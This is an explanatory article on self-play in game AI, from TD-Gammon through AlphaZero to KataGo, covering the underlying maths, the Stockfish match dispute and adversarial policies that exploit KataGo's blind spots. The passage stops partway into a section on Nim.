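# Self-play in games: how cheap, exact feedback produced superhuman programs, and where the method stopped working

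## What self-play is and why games suit it

In self-play, a game-playing program trains against current or past copies of itself. It starts with random moves, plays a very large number of games, and after each one shifts slightly towards whatever tended to win. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the method from Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s through a backgammon program of the early 1990s to the Go programs of DeepMind, an AI company. One of these, AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi without studying any human games.

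### Learning from a result

Self-play belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program faces a situation, such as a board position, and takes an action. The rule that picks the action is called the policy, and today it is usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. The program occasionally receives a reward, a number that training is meant to maximize. In a board game the reward is typically +1 for a win and -1 for a loss, given only at the end. The value of a situation is the average final result expected from it.

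Self-play gives a program only the result of each game, whereas most other machine learning supplies the right answer for every example. If a player loses after thirty moves, some of those moves were probably still excellent. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes this as the problem of credit assignment, which is how to divide one late reward among all the actions that came before it.

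The crudest solution relies on playing many games. After a win, the program slightly raises the probability of every action it took, and after a loss it slightly lowers those probabilities. A single correction can encourage blunders or discourage good moves, but a move that helps will turn up in more wins than losses, so its probability rises over enough games. Estimating the value of each position makes the process less wasteful, because the program can make corrections before the game ends. If it expected a result of 0.1 before its move and expects 0.4 a turn later, that is some evidence that the move was good.

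Either way, learning like this consumes an enormous amount of practice. A game played by self-play has four things to offer such a learner:

- Exact rules that a computer can run fast. Software that computes what follows from each action is a simulator, and for chess or backgammon the simulator is the game itself, with nothing approximated.
- A final result that nobody disputes.
- Free restarts. A lost game costs a little computing time, and the next one starts at once.
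- An opponent who is always at the learner's level.

Tesauro saw early that the simulator was important. He contrasted games with financial trading, where a program may have only a fixed set of historical data to learn from, and with robot control, where a program may first have to learn how motor commands produce movement.

The matched opponent comes from self-play, whereas the other three come from the game, and its usefulness is easy to underrate. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain it with the Elo model, the rating system used in chess. If *d* is the difference between two players' ratings, the stronger one wins with probability

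P = 1 / (1 + e^(-αd)),

where α is a positive constant. The slope of this curve is αP(1 - P), which measures how much a small gain in skill changes the win rate. Against an equal opponent, P is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25α. Against an opponent the learner already beats 99 times in 100, the slope is about 0.01α, so the same gain in skill leaves a trace some 25 times fainter. A hopelessly strong opponent is just as uninformative. A copy stays at the steep part of the curve throughout training, and Plaat adds that this amounts to a syllabus: the copy poses easy problems while the learner is weak and harder ones as it improves, without any teacher having to put them in order.

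### TD-Gammon

The early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM. Backgammon is a race between two players who move their pieces according to dice. With 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, a player faces several hundred continuations per turn, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. This made deep tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move, impractical, so a good program had to judge positions with little or no lookahead.

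TD-Gammon's judgement came from a small neural network, which took in a position and estimated the chances of each possible outcome. To choose a move, the program scored every position it could legally reach and took the best. The same network moved for both sides. After every move, Tesauro's learning rule changed the network's weights *w* as follows (for one output Y of the network):

w(t+1) - w(t) = α [Y(t+1) - Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t-k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t.

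Here α is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. The bracket is the difference between two successive estimates. If the position looks better now than it did a move ago, the earlier estimate was probably too low. The gradient ∇Y(k) gives the direction to change the weights to raise the estimate for position k, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction fades for positions further back. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. This is the only step that uses the outcome of the game. In every earlier step, the network adjusts its estimates towards its own later ones, which works because the later estimates are closer to the actual result.

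Tesauro doubted that self-play would teach the network to play sensibly. With both sides moving at random, games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. But within a few thousand games the network had learned elementary tactics such as hitting the opponent's exposed pieces and protecting its own. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units, given only the raw position, played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon. That program had learned from recorded expert games and had won the 1989 International Computer Olympiad.

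To improve the network further, he gave it Neurogammon's hand-crafted features, which encode concepts that experts use. The versions that became famous therefore used human knowledge to describe the position, but not examples of how to play it. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players in 1991. Version 2.0, with more training and a shallow search, lost 7 points over 38 exhibition games in 1992, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

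Forty games with dice are too few to establish parity. The effect on human play is arguably better evidence. For some thirty years experts had answered certain opening rolls with a bold move known as slotting. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a quieter alternative, a few top players tried it and did well in tournaments, and slotting all but vanished. (The analysis consisted of TD-Gammon playing each position out thousands of times against itself, so the tournaments are the more independent check.)

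Tesauro himself attributed much of this to backgammon. The dice create varied positions even if the players don't seek them, and they help ensure that even random play eventually ends in a result. In a game without chance, a program that plays itself may see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a very poor strategy that works against a copy with the same weaknesses. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. Tesauro suggested adding randomness artificially, for instance by varying the starting positions or having the network choose its moves probabilistically.

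### When beating a copy is enough

Blind spots like these raise the more general question of why a program that succeeds against itself in training should also succeed against other opponents.

For one class of games there is a mathematical answer. A two-player zero-sum game is a game for two in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest interesting example. These are the row player's rewards:

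| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | -1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | -1 |
| Scissors | -1 | +1 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other side. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players reach it by choosing each move a third of the time. The exploitability of a fixed strategy is the amount that an opponent trained specifically against it can win. If a player chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. The strategy's exploitability is therefore 0.25 per game, the opponent's average profit. The equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

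In 1928 John von Neumann proved, in his minimax theorem, that every finite two-player zero-sum game has optimal strategies of this sort, provided that players may randomise. To see why they are safe, suppose strategies *p* and *q* form an equilibrium and give the first player an average result of *v*. By definition, the second player cannot gain by abandoning *q*. Since the second player's gains are the first player's losses, no departure from *q* can push the first player below *v*. Whoever plays *p* therefore averages at least *v* against any opponent. If the game is balanced, *v* is zero and the equilibrium player does not lose on average.

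According to Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game will not lose on average, provided the rules favour neither side or the players take turns on the favoured side. It isn't guaranteed to win, though. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability will tie on average even with someone who always plays rock. This matters less in complicated games, where ordinary opponents make mistakes that lose to an equilibrium strategy. Brown and Sandholm note that every superhuman program for a two-player zero-sum game up to that time tried to approximate an equilibrium rather than look for its opponents' weaknesses.

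So in these games a copy of the program can stand in for every other opponent, as long as training gets close to equilibrium. The argument fails if there are more than two players or if their interests are not opposed.

When players share interests, self-play can teach a program to coordinate with copies of itself but not with other partners. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give the example of a game in which two players each choose *a* or *b* and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The game has two equilibria, both choosing *a* and both choosing *b*. A program that trains with copies of itself may settle on *a* and score perfectly, while a second program trained the same way settles on *b*. When the two programs play each other, both score 0. Each has learned a convention, a way of coordinating that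 works only if the other players follow it. Conventions cause much more trouble when the partners are human, as in the board game Diplomacy.

Adding a third player breaks the guarantee, even if the game stays zero-sum. In another of MacQueen and Wright's examples, one player can relax or defend, while two others can attack either each other or the first player. In one equilibrium, the two attack each other and the first relaxes. Neither attacker gains by switching targets alone, because the other's attack would then succeed. But if both switch to attacking the first player, that player loses twice the stake despite following its equilibrium strategy, because equilibrium only considers one player changing at a time.

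Small experiments support this. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) reports that none of several variants of self-play could reliably secure an equal share in the worst case when tested in two simple symmetric games for more than two players. These are toy games, though, and self-play can succeed without a guarantee. Brown and Sandholm's own program beat elite professionals at six-player poker, although no theorem implied that it would. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) points out that two-player zero-sum encounters are rare outside games, so self-play lacks a guarantee in most situations there.

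### Going round in a circle

Even in a game between two players with opposed interests, the guarantee applies only to an equilibrium strategy, and self-play has to reach one before its program has that guarantee. The simplest form of self-play trains a new program to beat the current one, then repeats the process with the new program. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this assumes a program able to beat its latest predecessor can also beat all the earlier ones.

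In rock-paper-scissors, a program can keep beating its previous version without improving. Suppose the first version always plays rock. The best response to rock is paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock, so after three rounds of training the program is back where it began. Each version beat its predecessor in every game, so a chart of those results would suggest steady progress, even though exploitability stayed at its maximum of one point per game.

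Real games mix the two patterns. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game between programs splits into a transitive part, in which a single rating determines who beats whom, and a cyclic part, in which wins against some opponents come with losses against others. Cycles are common in games where players move simultaneously or where one has information another lacks, as in poker. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that self-play provably converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games without such hidden information. Convergence is less reliable in practice because neural networks find only approximate best responses. *DiffFP* (2025) lists persistent cycles among the reasons self-play often fails to converge. It adds that progress can stall even in games without cycles if training gets stuck in a local optimum or the network cannot represent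 the strategy it needs.

The usual remedy is to use the program's past strategies as well as its latest one. A program that cycles once through rock, paper and scissors has played each equally often, so its average strategy is exactly the equilibrium, although no single version is close to it. In fictitious play, each new version trains against the average of its opponent's past strategies. Regret matching, the learning rule behind the strongest poker programs, also relies on an average over all of training. Other builders keep a pool of old versions and draw opponents from it.

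Backgammon had exact rules and a clear result, it could be restarted at will, and a copy of the program was an adequate substitute for another opponent. Hardly any task outside games has all four of these properties, and many games don't either. For each system after TD-Gammon, we should therefore ask which property was missing and what its builders used instead.

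## Go, chess and shogi: from AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Go, chess and shogi suit self-play for the same four reasons as backgammon. (Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.) None of the three games has dice, so nothing in the rules keeps a self-taught program from settling into a narrow repertoire. Judging positions at a glance is also risky, because one precise sequence of moves may decide the result.

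Chess programs had long searched millions of positions per second and scored them with formulas that experts helped to tune. This approach worked poorly in Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, and researchers doubted that anyone could write a usable formula for judging an unfinished game. Between 2015 and 2017 DeepMind solved the problem by combining neural networks with tree search, at first using a great deal of human data and then using none.

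### AlphaGo: human games first

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the original AlphaGo was trained in stages. In the first stage, imitation learning, a policy network learned to predict the moves humans played in 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. On positions outside its training data, the network picked the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other group.

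A copy of this network then improved by playing against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. It used the crude learning rule, which gives every move in a game the same credit or blame, depending on the result. Even so, the trained copy beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games.

The last stage trained a second network to estimate the value of a position. Training it on human games worked poorly because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games in its training data and 0.37 on new ones. The network needed more unrelated games than the human record contained, but even this early version of the program could generate them by playing itself. The team had it play 30 million games and took one position from each, which gave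 errors of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions.

AlphaGo chose its moves with a tree search in which the policy network suggested candidates. The search scored each position it reached by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, in which a much simpler policy quickly played the game to the end. The imitation network worked better in this search than the self-play network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because human moves cover a range of promising ideas, whereas self-play training concentrates on the single best move.

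AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo Lee placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above an opposing stone. Players learn to use this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind recalls that onlookers thought the operator might have made a mistake. AlphaGo Lee had begun by imitating humans, but this did not confine it to human ideas.

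### AlphaGo Zero: starting from random moves

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used no human games. The team also removed the hand-made features, leaving only the stones on the board as input, replaced the two networks with one, and stopped using rollouts (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports two training runs. In the shorter one, the program played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. The longer run used a bigger network and produced 29 million games over 40 days. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, by 89 games to 11.

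Neither score isolates the effect of dropping human data. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than AlphaGo Lee. When the team trained different designs on the same data, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master shared the newer design, but it still used rollouts and hand-made features, and its training started from human games.

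For a cleaner comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves. This network played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves (54.3% against 49.0% for the self-taught network of the same size). The comparison shows that self-play beats imitation alone, but not that a program which imitates first and then plays itself for long enough would end up weaker than AlphaGo Zero.

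AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go, including joseki, the standard corner sequences that players have refined over centuries. It later dropped some of them in favour of variations nobody had seen. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Silver says that the program found all the human joseki and that professionals now study its replacements. The AlphaGo Zero paper charts only five of the human sequences. Unlike human beginners, who meet ladders almost at once, the program mastered these long capturing sequences only late in training.

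The programmers still built in some human knowledge. They supplied the rules and a scoring method, used a network suited to grids, and exploited the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections.

### The training loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. At its centre is a single neural network,

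(p, v) = f(s).

The input *s* is the current position and the few positions before it. The output **p** is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and *v* is a number between -1 and 1 that estimates the final result for the player about to move. The network's weights start out random, so neither output is useful at first.

The program does not simply play the move that **p** favours. Before every move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by following one line of play at a time. Each such line is a simulation, and AlphaZero ran 800 of them per move in training. For each move *a* from a position *s* in the tree, the search keeps three numbers:

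- P(s, a), the probability that the network gave the move;
- N(s, a), the number of simulations that have followed it;
- Q(s, a), the average value of the positions that those simulations reached.

At every position, a simulation follows the move with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + k × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where the sum covers all moves *b* available in *s*, and *k* is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. The Q term favours moves that have worked well so far. The rest is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried.

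In an invented example, a position has three legal moves, *k* is 1, and 36 simulations have already passed through it, so the square root is 6.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 6 / 26 = 0.14 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.3 | 9 | 0.20 | 0.3 × 6 / 10 = 0.18 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | -0.10 | 0.1 × 6 / 3 = 0.20 | 0.10 |

The next simulation follows B, even though the network gives A twice the probability. It continues by the same rule until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once, and the search passes the estimate back along the line, reversing its sign wherever the other player is to move. N for move B rises from 9 to 10. If the estimate is 0.50 for the player choosing between A, B and C, Q for move B becomes (9 × 0.20 + 0.50) / 10 = 0.23.

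As the search continues, it directs more simulations to the moves whose averages stay high. If the three averages settled at 0.10, 0.23 and -0.10, the formula would divide 800 simulations into roughly 120 for A, 672 for B and 8 for C. Dividing these counts by 800 gives new probabilities, **π** = (0.15, 0.84, 0.01). The network's original probabilities were (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the search has moved the highest probability from A to B.

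The program draws its move from **π**, then searches again for the other side, and so on until the game ends. The rules then give the result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. Training takes positions from many such games and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z - v)² - π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If *v* was 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 - 0.2)² = 0.64. The middle term penalises the network for assigning low probabilities to moves that the search favoured. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In the example, this term starts at 1.11 and would fall to its minimum of 0.48 if **p** matched **π** exactly. The last term, scaled by a small constant *c*, discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from memorising its training games.

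### Why the search can teach the network

The network learns from data that it helped to produce, but it can still improve because the rules of the game supply extra information. The probabilities in **p** come from one evaluation of the current position, whereas **π** draws on hundreds of evaluations of later positions, which tend to be easier to judge because they are nearer the end. Whenever a simulation reaches the end of the game, the search uses the true result instead of an estimate. If the network overrates a move that has a simple refutation, some simulations will find the refutation, the move's average value will drop, and later simulations will explore other moves.

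Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging over many positions also helps, because it lets the network's errors largely cancel out. Traditional chess programs instead assume that each side picks the move with the best score, so one badly misjudged position can determine which move the program chooses.

A tournament in the AlphaGo Zero paper shows how much search improved the program's play. Silver and colleagues entered the program trained for 40 days twice, once with search and once with the network alone, playing the move it rated most probable. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. A 200-point lead on this scale corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

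Training repeatedly moves the network towards the result of the search, and each new search starts from the improved network. This also eases credit assignment, because the search provides a separate target for every move. Unlike TD-Gammon, AlphaZero adjusts all its value estimates directly towards the final result of the game.

The search can fail to correct the network, though, when the network gives a good move almost no probability, because 800 simulations may barely explore that move. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixed random noise into the probabilities at the top of the tree, with a weight of 25%. For the first 30 moves of each training game, it also chose moves in proportion to their visit counts instead of always taking the most visited. Both methods artificially add the kind of randomness that dice provide in backgammon, much as Tesauro had proposed. Self-play still misses some strategies,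 and strong Go programs trained this way have since lost to unusual ones that rarely or never came up in training.

### One algorithm for three games

AlphaZero needed only a few changes from AlphaGo Zero. It predicted the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in draws. It stopped using rotations and reflections of the board, which don't help in chess because pawns move only forwards. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network generated self-play games only after it won more than 55% of its evaluation games against the current best network. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used its latest network.

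Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the three games, but kept the same network design and nearly all the same settings. Chess arguably tested the method's generality more than its strength, because the network design suits Go, where the rules are the same all over the board and depend mostly on neighbouring points. A chess queen can cross the board in one move. They still had to encode how the pieces move, and they scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves.

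Each network trained for 700,000 steps, with 4,096 positions per step. At one second per move, AlphaZero passed Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. It passed Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, in less than two hours, and AlphaGo Lee in eight. The fully trained versions then played 100-game matches at one minute per move.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
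| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) |
| Won | 28 | 90 | 60 |
| Drawn | 72 | 2 | 0 |
| Lost | 0 | 8 | 40 |

The four hours that newspapers made much of were due more to the number of machines DeepMind had than to how little practice the program needed. During training, 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips generated the games, and 64 newer ones trained the network. Each search in chess took 40 milliseconds, so at about 80 moves per game, 44 million games required roughly 39,000 hours of searching. That would take one chip four and a half years, but 5,000 chips working in parallel could do it in about eight hours.

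Training for Go may have taken much more computing than the table suggests. The journal version of the paper, published a year later, gives 13 days of training for Go, with 16 chips training the network instead of 64. If the 5,000 game-generating chips ran throughout, they did about 178 chip-years of work. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero also relied on Google's immense resources, though it needed less computing power than its predecessors. Playing took much less computing power than training, and a finished AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs.

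### The dispute over Stockfish

The chess result quickly drew objections. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, complained about the fixed minute per move, since his team had worked hard to make Stockfish spend longer on critical decisions. He also said that Stockfish was running a year-old version, and that its one gigabyte of memory for storing analysed positions was far too small for 64 parallel threads. Others argued that the match would have been closer if Stockfish had had its usual database of opening moves. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected to the hardware, because AlphaZero used Google's special chips while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors.

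*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) answered most of this with a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship, with 32 gigabytes of memory for analysed positions. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book, as well as matches that started from the opening positions of the 2016 championship.

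These conditions did make a difference. If a draw counts as half a win, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and 57% in the second. Under the usual Elo formula, those scores correspond to leads of about 100 and 50 points. Both figures are rough because frequent draws in chess tend to compress the scale. Stockfish's supporters had a point about the original margin, but they were wrong about who would win.

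The objection that AlphaZero won because of faster hardware is hard to settle, because Stockfish could not use TPUs. In the second match, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero did far more computation on each position, which its TPUs made practical. Silver and colleagues let each program use the hardware it was designed for. They also gave AlphaZero a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and it still won. This makes it hard to attribute the whole result to faster chips, though the match still compared combinations of program and hardware.

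In shogi the margin was much larger. Some observers had also criticised Elmo's settings, but under the revised conditions AlphaZero won 91.2% of the games. It won 46% even with a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time.

Stockfish's strength matters more than AlphaZero's exact margin over it in judging what self-play can achieve. Chess programs had been stronger than the best humans for two decades, with human expertise built into their evaluation and search. AlphaZero reached at least the same level given only the rules. Silver and colleagues also report that independent training runs reached similar strength, so the result did not depend on one lucky run.

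### What open programs did to the cost

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outsiders could test the method only by rebuilding it. Leela Chess Zero, an open project, did this for chess, using self-play games that volunteers generated on their own computers. It reached roughly the strength of Stockfish and competed with it for several championships, though Stockfish has since become the stronger program. The method therefore worked without DeepMind's engineers or Google's data centres, but the project mostly spread the computation over many people rather than reducing it.

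KataGo, a Go program that David Wu released in 2019, reduced the computation needed for training. After 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, it surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero for Go, which had used about 2,000. Wu estimated the reduction at roughly fiftyfold. Part of it came from getting more feedback from each game. Besides the winner, KataGo's network learned to predict the final score and which player would own each of the 361 points on the board, so a single game provided hundreds of training signals about why one side had won. The network also received some information specific to Go, such as which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder. KataGo therefore gave up a little of AlphaZero's generality to train with much less computation, but it still learned to play without any human games.

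## Positions that self-play never taught the Go programs

A game of Go always ends with a correct score, but that score is evidence only about the positions that came up in the game. There are roughly 10^172 possible positions, so even a program that plays tens of millions of games against itself encounters almost none of them. In the rest, it relies on its network to generalise from the positions it has encountered. Matches against strong players test this poorly, because strong players mostly steer towards the same sensible positions as the program. A harder test is to train an opponent solely to find the program's mistakes.

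### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo's strongest network, which they froze so that it could no longer learn. The attacker used an AlphaZero-style network and search, with two changes. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When its search looked ahead, it took KataGo's replies from KataGo's network instead of its own. The team therefore needed to query KataGo's network on any position, but the attacker never had access to the weights.

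An attacker that starts with random moves would lose almost every game to KataGo at full strength. The team therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo, switched to stronger versions as the attacker's win rate rose, and finally let KataGo search more deeply.

The first successful attack relied on something close to a technicality in the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The attacker left stones in KataGo's territory, and when KataGo passed too early, the attacker also passed and won on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search, but it lost all 1,000 test games after the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early.

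They then trained a new attacker against the patched program and found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large group that closes into a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Losing so many stones at once decides the game. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

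The attack also worked against the original KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 simulations per move already make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search helped, but far less than one might expect from AlphaZero. A likely reason is that the search scores positions with the same network, which repeats its error wherever the ring appears, so averaging the scores doesn't cancel it.

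Training the attacker took 14% of the computation used to train the KataGo network it beat, but that was still more than four times what KataGo used in 2019 to surpass ELF OpenGo.

The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles fade in games like Go as players become stronger. The attacker's 97.3% win rate also gives a minimum for KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as -1, the attacker gains about 0.95 points per game, out of a possible 1. KataGo is therefore far from an equilibrium strategy, which the mathematical guarantee for self-play requires.

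People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the Go server KGS. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against programs including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Tencent's FineArt. The computer attacker did less well against other programs, winning only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, presumably because it had trained to predict KataGo's replies.

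### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding the missing positions to training. In December 2022 they began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even with KataGo limited to 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half the original compute, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move. It still won by capturing a ring, but it set up the position slightly differently.

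In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two later versions of KataGo's defence. The December 2023 network had trained on these positions for more than twice as long, but a retrained attacker beat it in 65% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. KataGo's developers then added positions from the new attack to its training. Another retrained attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, with KataGo running 65,536 simulations per move. The defence made KataGo harder to beat but did not teach the network to judge rings in general.

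The team also found an attack on the December 2023 network that did not involve rings. KataGo gave up two stones for no benefit in a place where the rule against repeating a board position stopped it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo against the latest attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo reliably beat the attackers from all previous rounds, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it at 65,536 simulations. A separate attacker that had not taken part in these rounds won 81% at 512 simulations, using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into its target. This attacker won only 4% at 4,096 simulations, so search protected this version of KataGo from it much better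 than it had protected the original KataGo from the first cyclic attack.

Another possible cause was the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test of group safety that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of top humans at 32,768 simulations, but a retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 simulations, again by capturing rings.

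This rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same strength and habits may never set the trap. Their explanation is plausible, but their experiments cannot separate the effects of self-play from those of neural networks in general.

In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. Exploiters, opponents trained to find a program's weaknesses, also appear in other games. Researchers trained one against the Diplomacy program DORA, and DeepMind used them to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program.

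### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has kept improving in ordinary play. Its public training run has now produced about 95 million games, and its strongest network dates from April 2026. The project's update log lists stronger networks and new designs but contains nothing about cyclic attacks. The latest network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the current one would withstand a newly trained attacker.

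No professional now expects to beat a top program on equal terms, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026). In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage in each game. He had put his chances at about 10%. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes him as saying afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. In the deciding game he concentrated on territory and avoided complicated fights, a very different approach from the cyclic attack.

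The best human player alive needed a two-stone start to compete with KataGo at normal Go, but Pelrine could give an earlier version nine stones and still win by steering it into positions that self-play had not taught it to handle.

### Nim: a game with a known answer

Nobody knows the best move in every Go position, so an attack can reveal a weakness but cannot show how common such weaknesses are. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, avoided this problem by studying Nim, a children's game with a complete solution. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

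To find the winner, write each heap as a sum of different powers of two. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, this gives:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If every total is even, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every total even. Here only the total of twos is odd, so the winning move is to take two counters from the heap of 3, leaving 1, 4 and 5. Any reply changes one heap, so it makes at least one total odd, and the first player can always make them all even again. The empty board has only even totals, so the first player eventually takes the last counter.

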